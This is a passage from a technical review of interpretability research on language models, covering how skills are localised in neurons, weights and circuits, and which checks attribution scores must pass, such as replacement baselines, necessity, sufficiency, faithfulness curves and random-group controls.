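| Both sets contain versions of the same question | Give all versions of a question the same random label |

Ordinary label shuffling doesn't detect the third leak, because it gives different labels to versions of the same question. MCEval8K could have this leak because three of its multilingual tasks contain every item in five languages. If Zhao and colleagues split these at random, many test questions had translations in the training set. This can't explain the forest's perfect scores, though, because none of them were on those three tasks.

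Shuffling labels within groups can also rule out shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For PAWS, one could shuffle labels among pairs of similar length and word overlap. A probe that relied on those features would do nearly as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

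*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's internal state "genuinely encodes the target property", but a model can encode a property without using it, and only an intervention can show whether it is used. Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, although another test in the paper had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels always comes from the probe and never from the model's own state.

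### Helpful and harmful neurons

Li and colleagues intervene on the neurons they select. Their method, NeuronLLM, looks for "good" neurons that help with a task and "bad" ones that hinder it:

1. Take five multiple-choice questions from a task and make three versions of each, with the options in a different order.
2. Score every feed-forward neuron by integrated gradients, with the probability of the right option among the four as *F*, and add up the scores over the three versions.
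3. For each question, list the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. Discard any neuron that is on a high list for one question and a low list for another.
4. Add up the remaining scores over the five questions, and keep the top 100 neurons as good and the bottom 100 as bad.

Changing the order of the options helps to exclude neurons that only make a particular letter more likely. To improve performance, Li and colleagues double the activations of good neurons and set those of bad neurons to zero. To reduce it, they do the opposite. They change 100 neurons and test the effect on four tasks covering named entities, phrase structure, sentiment and common sense. The table shows the average percentage change in accuracy relative to the original. The middle column of each group shows the result of changing only good neurons, and the last column shows the best result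 of any earlier method.

| Model | Fall: good and bad | Fall: good only | Fall: earlier methods | Rise: good and bad | Rise: good only | Rise: earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 51.4 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 54.2 | 46.0 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 33.0 | 22.8 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 |

In Llama2-7B, accuracy on common-sense questions either fell from 56 per cent to about 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, or rose to about 61 per cent. Choosing neurons at random or by activation had almost no useful effect.

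Li and colleagues tried different proportions of good and bad neurons and reported the best, which gives the combined results an unfair advantage. The "good only" results don't depend on that choice, and they still beat the earlier methods. The changes may differ in size on ordinary questions, since the test set was half questions that Llama2-7B had answered well and half questions it had answered badly.

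Li and colleagues also provide direct evidence that some methods find neurons for the answer format. On 300 questions about named entities, they strengthened neurons chosen by an earlier method that targets the right answer's probability among all tokens. The right option's probability rose by 139 per cent on average, but the wrong options' probabilities also rose, by 106 per cent. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability of all four options on 272 of the 300 questions. The neurons therefore influenced whether the model answered with an option letter at least as much as they influenced which letter it chose. Strengthening NeuronLLM's good neurons and silencing its bad ones raised the right option's probability by 184 per cent and lowered the wrong options' probabilities by 21 per cent.

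Even so, many of NeuronLLM's neurons aren't specific to one task. Li and colleagues took 100 neurons that the method had selected for more than one task and used them to reduce performance on all four tasks. Average accuracy fell by 38.5 per cent in Llama2-7B. In Baichuan2-7B it fell by 53.0 per cent, almost as much as with the neurons selected for each task separately. These neurons might support general language ability or help the models answer multiple-choice questions.

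The neurons left after excluding the shared ones had more specific effects. In Llama2-7B, using the sentiment neurons to improve performance raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7 per cent and lowered common-sense accuracy by 11.8 per cent. Using the common-sense neurons raised common-sense accuracy by 10.7 per cent and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3 per cent. If these neurons only helped the model answer in the right format, using them should have improved both tasks.

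## Does a skill sit in few neurons or in many?

Li and colleagues roughly halved Llama2-7B's average accuracy on four tasks by changing 100 of its 352,256 feed-forward neurons. Zhao and colleagues, working on the same model, conclude that skill neurons are "broadly distributed and substitutable". These results conflict less than they appear to, because researchers use "locating a skill" to mean several different things. It can mean finding neurons that researchers can use to predict the right answer, finding a small set of parts that preserves a behaviour when they alter the rest of the model, or finding a small set whose removal destroys the behaviour.

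### Low-ranked neurons still predict the answer

Zhao and colleagues' magnitude vote uses a ranking of all neurons. They divided this ranking into 5,504 sets of 64 neurons and tested each set separately. On the six tasks they plot, accuracy fell only slowly down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked sets did better than guessing.

Majority voting accounts for part of this. If 64 neurons were each right on 55 per cent of two-option questions, and their errors were independent, the vote would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

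The backward pass also spreads information widely, because every neuron in a layer gets its activation gradient from the same vector *g*, the gradient at the layer's output. Llama2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, but *g* has only 4,096 entries. If *g* varies systematically with which answer is right, nearly every neuron's gradient will too, even if the neuron contributes nothing to the answer.

"Substitutable" suggests the stronger claim that one set of neurons could replace another inside the model. Testing this would require removing the top-ranked sets and checking whether the model can still do the task. Zhao and colleagues changed no activations in this experiment, so their results show only that many sets of neurons contain information about the answer.

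### Copying a skill into the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for individual weights instead of neurons. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) and built a hybrid of the two, which they call a graft:

θ*graft* = γ × θ*fine-tuned* + (1 − γ) × θ*original*

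Here θ is all the weights, and γ is a mask with a one or a zero for each weight. Weights with a one take their fine-tuned values, and the rest keep their original values. With this method, locating a skill means finding a mask with very few ones that preserves the fine-tuned model's accuracy. To find one, Panigrahi and colleagues started from the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then adjusted the mask for 100 gradient steps to reduce the graft's errors on the task.

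In RoBERTa-base, masks covering 0.01 per cent of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task when the training sets were large. With small training sets, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly short of 95 per cent. For GPT-2, the masks had to cover 0.05 per cent of the weights. Choosing weights at random, or choosing those that had changed most, worked much worse for masks this small.

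The 95 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much of the skill the graft kept, because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, a two-way task about whether a passage answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent. The graft kept 96 per cent of the accuracy but only 91 per cent of the margin over guessing. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer about 89 per cent of the time.

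A graft shows where fine-tuning made the changes that matter, not where the whole skill is. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even with 90 per cent of its fine-tuned weights in place. The few thousand copied weights therefore depend on much of what the model had already learned. They may also be spread across many neurons. A feed-forward neuron in RoBERTa-base has 1,536 weights, so 8,500 weights could fill six neurons or be scattered over thousands.

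When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task, plain stochastic gradient descent produced small grafts, but AdamW, a more common optimiser, did so only if the training also penalised the total absolute change in the weights. Training on eight tasks at once produced small grafts even with AdamW. The masks for these tasks overlapped very little, and most grafts helped only with their own task and a few similar ones, which is good evidence that the masks were specific to their tasks.

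### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Choosing "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent" is a much narrower skill than answering questions, so researchers can test it more precisely. Arora and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with RelP, the modified one-pass gradient method, and kept the top *k* as a circuit. They then measured *m*, the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, under different interventions:

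faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m₀*) ÷ (*m* in the full model − *m₀*)

completeness = (*m* without the circuit − *m₀*) ÷ (*m* in the full model − *m₀*)

"Without" here means setting neurons to their average activations, and *m₀* is the result of doing so to all of them. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This completeness is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients with the same name.)

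About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, counting a neuron once for each token position where it matters. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. However, the test sentences follow fixed templates, so the average activations still supply what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons distinguish singular from plural within that setting, while the attention layers work as usual. The number also depends on the unit. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they built circuits from the individual entries of each layer's output vector instead of from neurons.

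The circuit for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" was less tidy. Attribution identified 257 neurons, of which 23 were selected by hand and sorted into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Rescaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can control one step of the reasoning, but the full list was too long and varied to interpret without manual selection.

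Yao and colleagues followed an agreement circuit through training in ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds and one version of Pythia-1B. The test sentences began with phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The models learned the task within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when Pythia-1B reached 99.0 per cent accuracy.

To measure the circuit's size, Yao and colleagues used the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which they call the agreement gap. They define two quantities:

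necessity = (*G* − *G* with the circuit at its average activations) ÷ *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G* with activations copied from the opposite sentence) ÷ (*G* − *G*′)

*G* is the normal gap between the two verbs, and *G*′ is the gap between the same verbs after the opposite sentence, whose subject has the other grammatical number, such as "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject's position were needed to reach 50 per cent on both measures.

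In most runs, the number of neurons needed fell after the model had already mastered the task, though not steadily. Pythia-1B needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two versions of Pythia-410M, the count rose sharply at the points where the training loss had suddenly jumped. The attention heads that carry information about grammatical number to the verb also changed, and accuracy alone would not have revealed either change. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

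For the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues pruned the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting their activations to average values reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. Copying their activations from the opposite sentence changed the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 per cent. Intervening on about 6,000 times as many neurons along the same route raised these figures only to 83 and 88 per cent. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73 per cent necessity and 82 per cent sufficiency, but failed on templates with an added adverb.

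The count of 18 is not an estimate of everything the model uses for agreement. The researchers chose some candidates by hand and removed those that added little, and they acknowledge that another head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. They also left out the first feed-forward layer, where the model may first represent number, because disabling it damaged the whole model.

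### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a similarly small group for one step of arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that copying the stream's values along them, from one prompt to another, would change the answer as if the sum itself had changed. They then looked in layer 18 for neurons that write mainly in those directions. If **R** projects a vector onto the directions and *v* is a neuron's output vector, the score is

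write score = ‖**R***v*‖ ÷ ‖*v*‖

Twenty-eight of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on additions from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting the other 14,308 to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of the extra errors in the second test were on additions of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons that matter for those additions.

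The model adds numbers with groups of neurons rather than any single neuron. As the sum increases, each neuron's activation repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum's position in that cycle. For a period of 10, this position is the sum's last digit, and for a period of 2, it is whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers.

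The model uses the same mechanism for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the residual stream into an addition prompt, the model output the intermediate sum. The sum was right for 63 per cent of the questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as the month twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed at the conversion. The 28 neurons therefore carry out a step that several skills share, but answering a calendar question also requires other parts of the model.

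### Searching without choosing a skill

Agreement and addition may be unusually easy to isolate. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for groups of neurons first and working out what they do afterwards. The search, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B, has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, score the neurons at the last token by the size of activation times gradient. Keep the top five in each layer.
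2. Build a graph that links neurons selected on the same prompts. The strength of each link measures how far the number of shared prompts exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict, in standard deviations. Keep links with at least five shared prompts and a strength of at least 8.
3. Use the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely linked groups, to divide the graph into communities. Do this at six levels of detail, discard communities with more than 128 neurons, and set aside 17 "always on" neurons that rank in the top five on more than a fifth of prompts.
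4. Test the communities on another ten million prompts.

The correction in the second step prevents neurons from forming a community just because each is common. The last step uses the three zeroing tests from the comparison of eight scores. One community, which promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an", shows how they work. It has six neurons in six different layers, and those layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an":

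| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | What the test measures | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The six in the community | Whether the community is necessary | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | Whether the layers are necessary | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the same four | Whether the community is sufficient | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The second test matters because any group of neurons would pass the third if the layers contributed nothing to the prediction. Removing the six selected neurons harmed the prediction more than removing nearly everything in their layers, which suggests some of the remaining neurons push the prediction in the wrong direction when the six are missing.

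Each neuron looked unimportant when removed alone. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts, setting the layers' other neurons to zero except for the four always-on ones. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six present and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed. It rose to 0.65 when the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons were both removed, and to 2.20 when the layer-12 neuron was removed as well. The layer-14 neuron was the most effective alone, giving a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were missing. Yet the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons could replace it, with a divergence of about 0.2.

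Other communities have less redundancy. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The search also found nine neurons that choose between "is" and "are" after "there", 42 that help with multiplication, and eight in layers 18 and 19 that are necessary and sufficient on a range of addition prompts. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 addition neurons in layer 18 alone. Even for one operation in one model, the number of neurons found therefore depends on how researchers select them and which prompts they use.

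For 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts, a community passed the three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when one community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3 per cent when it had to pass in twelve. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer covered 6.7 per cent of prompts. A covered prompt is only partly explained, since the tests leave the other layers intact and change activations only at the last token. Each prompt also had many chances to be covered, because the researchers tried every combination of a community's layers. In their smaller experiment, shuffled groups covered about 3 per cent of prompts, so a small group can sometimes pass even if its members don't usually work together.

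Most of the communities handle fairly simple patterns. A language model sorted those found at one level of detail into eight classes, based on their effects on example prompts. Communities that handle common phrases made up 42.3 per cent of the total and 31.3 per cent of the prompts covered. Those that handle grammar made up 2.9 per cent of communities but 15.3 per cent of prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and factual recall, accounted for 2.9 per cent of prompts. No class covers recognising paraphrases or judging sentiment, though ordinary text seldom requires a model to do either explicitly.

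The prompts without a community are weak evidence that the model spreads the work over many neurons. The search can miss a mechanism that is rare in the data, and each run of the Leiden algorithm puts a neuron in only one community even if it has several uses. Gradients can also miss redundant neurons in the first step. Shilov and colleagues suggest that models may have small groups of neurons dedicated to frequent computations that need precise answers, but note that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

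### How the findings fit together

Information about a skill can be readable from many neurons even when the model needs only a few. Suppose one neuron detects whether two sentences match and writes the result to the residual stream. Thousands of neurons in later layers may then respond slightly to that result. A probe could predict the answer from many different groups of these neurons, yet removing most of those groups would have little effect, while removing the original neuron would destroy the skill.

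Redundancy makes the second number hard to define. Zeroing the neurons in the "an" community one at a time would make all six look unimportant. A search for the smallest group that preserves most of the behaviour would return one or two neurons, and might return different ones each time. Measuring how much the model depends on the community requires removing several of its neurons together.

Small circuits also need the rest of the model in different ways:

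| Study | Parts found | Rest of the model when these parts are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Fewer than 8,500 weights | Original weights |
| Arora and colleagues | About 200 neurons | Other feed-forward neurons at their averages, attention intact |
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 neurons | Rest of one layer at zero, other layers intact |
| Shilov and colleagues | 6 neurons for "an" | Rest of six layers at zero except four neurons, other layers intact |

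None of these experiments shows that the listed parts could perform the skill alone. The findings are consistent with a few parts making the decisive difference on a narrow task while many others do the language processing that the task requires.

For the broader skills that Zhao and colleagues studied, one could test directly whether other neurons can substitute for the highest-ranked ones by removing the top 64, then the next 64, and so on, measuring the model's accuracy each time. If they can, accuracy should stay high through many removals. Li and colleagues damaged the same model by silencing 100 helpful neurons, which is some evidence against substitution, but they chose those neurons by a different score, so the ranking by Zhao and colleagues would still need its own test.

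## What checks must an attribution score pass?

An attribution score predicts what would happen if someone changed the model. One experiment is rarely enough to test it, because a score can be accurate for single neurons but not for groups, or can be high for neurons that matter for a task only because they matter for everything the model does. Testing can reasonably start with single neurons, which take little compute to test, and then move on to groups, new prompts and other tasks.

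### What replaces a removed neuron

Most of the checks involve removing neurons, so a researcher must first choose a value to replace each removed neuron's activation. In the toy network, *F* equals neuron A's activation, which is 2. Suppose A's activation averages 1.5 over a set of similar prompts and is 0.5 on a counterfactual prompt, meaning one with a small change that calls for a different answer.

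| Replacement | New activation | Fall in *F* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | How much does the neuron's whole output add to *F*? |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.5 | How much does it add beyond its usual amount? |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much of the difference between the two prompts comes from this neuron? |

The score must account for the value that replaces the activation. If the activation changes from *a* to *a*′, the first-order estimate of the fall in *F* is (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*F*/∂*a*, which is correct in all three rows. Activation times gradient is the same estimate with *a*′ set to zero, so it gives 2 in every row.

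The choice of replacement matters most for a neuron whose activation is the same on every prompt. Zero replacement removes its contribution, while the other two leave it unchanged. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, explain this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Zero replacement is appropriate when the goal includes finding the parts that make the model output a name. Mean replacement over similar sentences leaves the contribution of those parts in place and isolates the choice between the two names.

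Zero and mean replacement give similar results when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured the damage from both across a range of grammatical tests. The two measurements correlated at 0.988 or more in most models, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations were often far from zero.

Edits to parameters involve the same choice. Setting a neuron's output weights *v* to zero has the same effect as replacing its activation with zero at every position. Mean replacement also requires adding *āv* to the layer's output bias, where *ā* is the neuron's average activation. Replacing weights with the average weight is different from replacing activations with their mean. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that it had nearly the same effect as setting the weights to zero, but only because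 the average weight in a matrix is almost zero.

### Agreement with measured effects

The first check is whether the score predicts the effect of changing one neuron. A researcher takes a few hundred neurons, some at random and some from the top of the ranking, because most random neurons have effects too small to tell apart. Replacing each neuron's activation in turn gives a measured effect, *eᵢ*, to compare with its score, *sᵢ*. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings:

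ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of neurons and *dᵢ* is the difference between neuron *i*'s two ranks. A correlation near zero means the score does not predict the effect of this intervention, either because it assumes a different replacement or because the gradient is misleading. The correlation ignores size, but fitting a line to the measured effects as a function of the scores compares their sizes. The line's slope should be close to 1 if the score is meant to estimate the effect of removal.

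A language model has too many neurons to test every one. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, October 2026) instead used a small model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 604 adjustable connections between cell types, and Dhawan measured the effect of each one on two of the model's responses to moving stripes, in ten trained versions of the model. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between these effects and two kinds of gradient-based score.

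| Baseline in the score | Replacement in the measurement | First-order score | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Zero | Mean | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 0.38 |

Checking a zero-baseline first-order score by mean replacement would have suggested that gradients don't work. With a matching baseline, the same kind of score had a correlation of 0.87. The mismatch affected the top of the ranking less. The matched score's top 20 included about 13 of the 20 most important connections, and the mismatched score's included about 10. Integrated gradients probably did worse because their path changed all 604 connections together, whereas the measurements changed one at a time.

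Dhawan also found that replacing a connection's signal with its average over the same film preserves some information about that film, so the main results use averages from films of stripes moving in other directions. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to average over other prompts rather than over the tokens of the prompt being tested.

The fly model is not a transformer, and Dhawan scored connections instead of neurons, so the correlations may be quite different in a language model. The need to match the baseline should still apply, because it follows from the formula for the first-order estimate.

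### Removing the top neurons, or keeping only them

The next two checks test a group of neurons, *S*. Let *m* be the average of the target function over many prompts, and let "none" mean that every candidate neuron has its replacement value. Then

necessity = (*m*(full model) − *m*(without *S*)) ÷ (*m*(full model) − *m*(none))

sufficiency = (*m*(only *S*) − *m*(none)) ÷ (*m*(full model) − *m*(none))

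Sufficiency and necessity are both 1 for a group that fully accounts for the behavior. Arora and colleagues call sufficiency "faithfulness" in their study of subject–verb agreement, and necessity is 1 minus what they call "completeness".

A group can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and zero replaces them on removal:

| How the neurons combine | Necessity of the first | Sufficiency of the first |
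|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: *F* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *s₁* − *s₂*) | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed: *F* = the smaller of *s₁* and *s₂* | 1 | 0 |

Low necessity therefore means that either the neurons are unimportant or the model has backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for known backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), depending on the replacement. A ranking based on removing heads in combination scored at least 0.941 with every replacement.

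High sufficiency can also be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested attention heads that its method had scored near zero. When removed heads' outputs were replaced with zero, keeping only the low-scoring heads preserved much of Llama-3B's accuracy in several languages, yet removing them did far less damage than removing the high-scoring heads. According to the paper, either the model has redundant heads, or removing the other heads eliminates some that interfere with the answer.

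Even knowing every individual effect exactly may not be enough to find a small sufficient group. When Dhawan ranked the fly model's 604 connections by their true measured effects and set the unselected ones to zero, a median of 320 connections were needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on six of eight test films. When the leaky average was used as the replacement instead, a search found groups with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of the 16 successful groups contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the model's output. The other 13 could not have carried the signal and passed only because the replacement values carried it.

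### The faithfulness curve

A sufficiency score depends on how many neurons the researcher keeps. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, deal with this by testing many sizes. MIB is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose leaderboard Matryoshka attribution leads. Its circuit track covers four tasks: completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It evaluates a ranking of a model's components, usually the connections between its layers and attention heads, as follows:

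1. Keep the top-ranked share *k* and give everything else its value on a counterfactual prompt.
2. Compute the faithfulness *f*(*k*), which is the sufficiency formula with a difference between two logits as *m*.
3. Repeat this for ten values of *k* between 0.001 and 1, and join the results into a curve.

Two areas summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

The circuit performance ratio is higher for methods that rank helpful components first. The circuit–model distance is zero when circuits of every size favour the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

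The results support Dhawan's finding about baselines. For the name task in GPT-2, a first-order gradient score had a CMD of 0.03 with a counterfactual baseline and 0.29 with a mean baseline, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues expected the counterfactual baseline to do better because the evaluation uses counterfactual values. They were more surprised that measuring each connection's exact effect didn't always produce the best ranking. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the exact effects had a CMD of 0.49 on the name task, compared with 0.15 for the gradient estimate. They used fewer prompts for the exact method because it is slow, but they also note that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

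Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticise CPR for two reasons, although their own method scores highest on it. First, logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for failures at others. Second, the area weights each size in proportion to its range of *k*, so large circuits dominate.

Suppose one method finds a perfect circuit with 0.1 per cent of the connections, while another has a faithfulness of zero until it reaches 2 per cent. The first circuit is 20 times smaller, but its method's CPR is only 0.014 higher. If the second method's faithfulness were 3 instead of 1 when it keeps half of the connections, its CPR would rise by 0.8. A random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness has to rise from 0 to 1 between the last two circuit sizes, 50 and 100 per cent of the connections.

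Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, and plots that share against the logarithm of *k*, so every tenfold increase in size counts equally. If the second method's circuits never preferred the right answer at sizes below 2 per cent, its compactness would be 0.38 lower than the first's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this yes-or-no measure misses partial effects that don't change the preferred answer.

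CMD does not reward very high faithfulness, but Edin and colleagues object that it can penalise a method for correct attributions. A method that correctly identifies strongly harmful components will include them in the circuit because their scores are large in magnitude. These components lower the circuit's faithfulness, which raises the CMD.

### How much the details matter

Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. It tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside it with averages, at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this test at a time and got quite different results. When they replaced individual connections instead of whole outputs, the median score was well over 100 per cent, even though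 the original study had described the circuit in terms of connections. The score fell when they used values from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they ignored token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had used the same procedure.

The percentage also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138 per cent. Percentages can become very large on prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

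One test used a tiny transformer with a known circuit. One of the model's connections carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so it belongs in the circuit when activations are replaced with zeros but not when they are replaced with values from a counterfactual input. Three automatic methods had appeared to fail on this model because they used counterfactual values, while the supposedly correct circuit assumed zeros. When the methods and the circuit definition used the same kind of replacement, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

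The result of comparing two models' circuit sizes can also depend on the faithfulness threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. On the name task, both models needed the same number of connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, but the adversarially trained model needed substantially fewer to reach 90 or 95 per cent. Someone who tested only one threshold could conclude that adversarial training makes circuits smaller or that it makes no difference, depending on which one they chose.

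### Sixty-four neurons against a thousand random groups

Removing any group of neurons may do some damage, so a necessity score needs a comparison with random neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean replacement of the top 1 per cent of units lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.88 per cent on average. Replacing random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent, about three-quarters as much, so the first drop alone is weak evidence that the top units matter for grammar.

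Suppose a researcher selects 64 neurons for recognising paraphrases, and zeroing them lowers accuracy on new questions from 80 to 68 per cent, a fall of 12 percentage points. The comparison then works like this:

1. For each of the 64 neurons, draw a random substitute from the same layer with a similar average activation size.
2. Zero the 64 substitutes and measure the fall in accuracy on the same questions.
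3. Repeat until there are results for 1,000 random groups.
4. Count the random groups, *b*, that cause a fall of at least 12 points.

The p-value is the chance of a fall this large if the selected neurons were just another random group:

*p* = (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + 1,000)

The ones count the selected group itself, which brings the total to 1,001 groups. If the random groups cause an average fall of 1.5 points, and three of them cause a fall of 12 or more, *p* is 4 ÷ 1,001, or 0.004. That is good evidence for a single task. But a researcher who tested 22 tasks, as Zhao and colleagues did, would expect about one result below 0.05 by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 22 gives a stricter threshold of 0.0023, and 0.004 is above it. With 1,000 random groups, *p* cannot be lower than about 0.001, so testing many more tasks would require more groups.

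Comparison neurons must come from the same layers as the selected neurons, because some layers influence the output more than others. They should also have similar activation sizes, so that the selected neurons don't show a larger effect just because zeroing a more active neuron changes more. Matching on activation size times the norm of the neuron's output weights is better, because this product doesn't depend on how training scaled the neuron's weights. If activations are replaced with their mean instead of zero, neurons should be matched on how far their activation usually is from that mean. If the selected neurons are the most active in their layers, close matches may not exist, and the comparison then favours the selected neurons.

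Many studies use looser controls. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons for their role in grammar. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the next predicted word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for the same number of random neurons in each layer. The random neurons were probably less active, which could account for some of the gap. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) matched its random neurons by the type of weight matrix they came from, and also measured how many random neurons it would take to do as much damage as the selected ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took nearly 10 per cent of all neurons.

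Some interventions add a vector to the model's activations instead of removing neurons. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, use a control that shuffles the vector's entries and flips their signs at random. The control vector has the same length as the original, so any difference in effect must come from the vectors' directions.

### New prompts and new answers

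The neurons that score best on one set of prompts will have benefited partly from luck, so the removal tests should use different prompts. A simple measure of how well the result carries over is

transfer = necessity on new prompts ÷ necessity on the original prompts

Values well below 1 mean that the score reflected peculiarities of the original prompts. The new prompts should use different wording and different answer tokens to reveal neurons that only help produce a particular answer.

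An average can hide failures even on suitable prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual sentences. It was also more faithful when the second clause began with the first of the two names than when it began with the second. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Results from a single prompt can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit and the full model can agree on one input by coincidence, and that adding more of the right connections may temporarily make the agreement worse.

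The test prompts should also include questions that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit by how often it makes the same choice as the full model, whether or not the choice is correct. By this standard, a circuit that answers correctly where the model fails is missing part of what explains the model's behaviour, although an accuracy test would count this as an improvement.

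### Harm to other tasks

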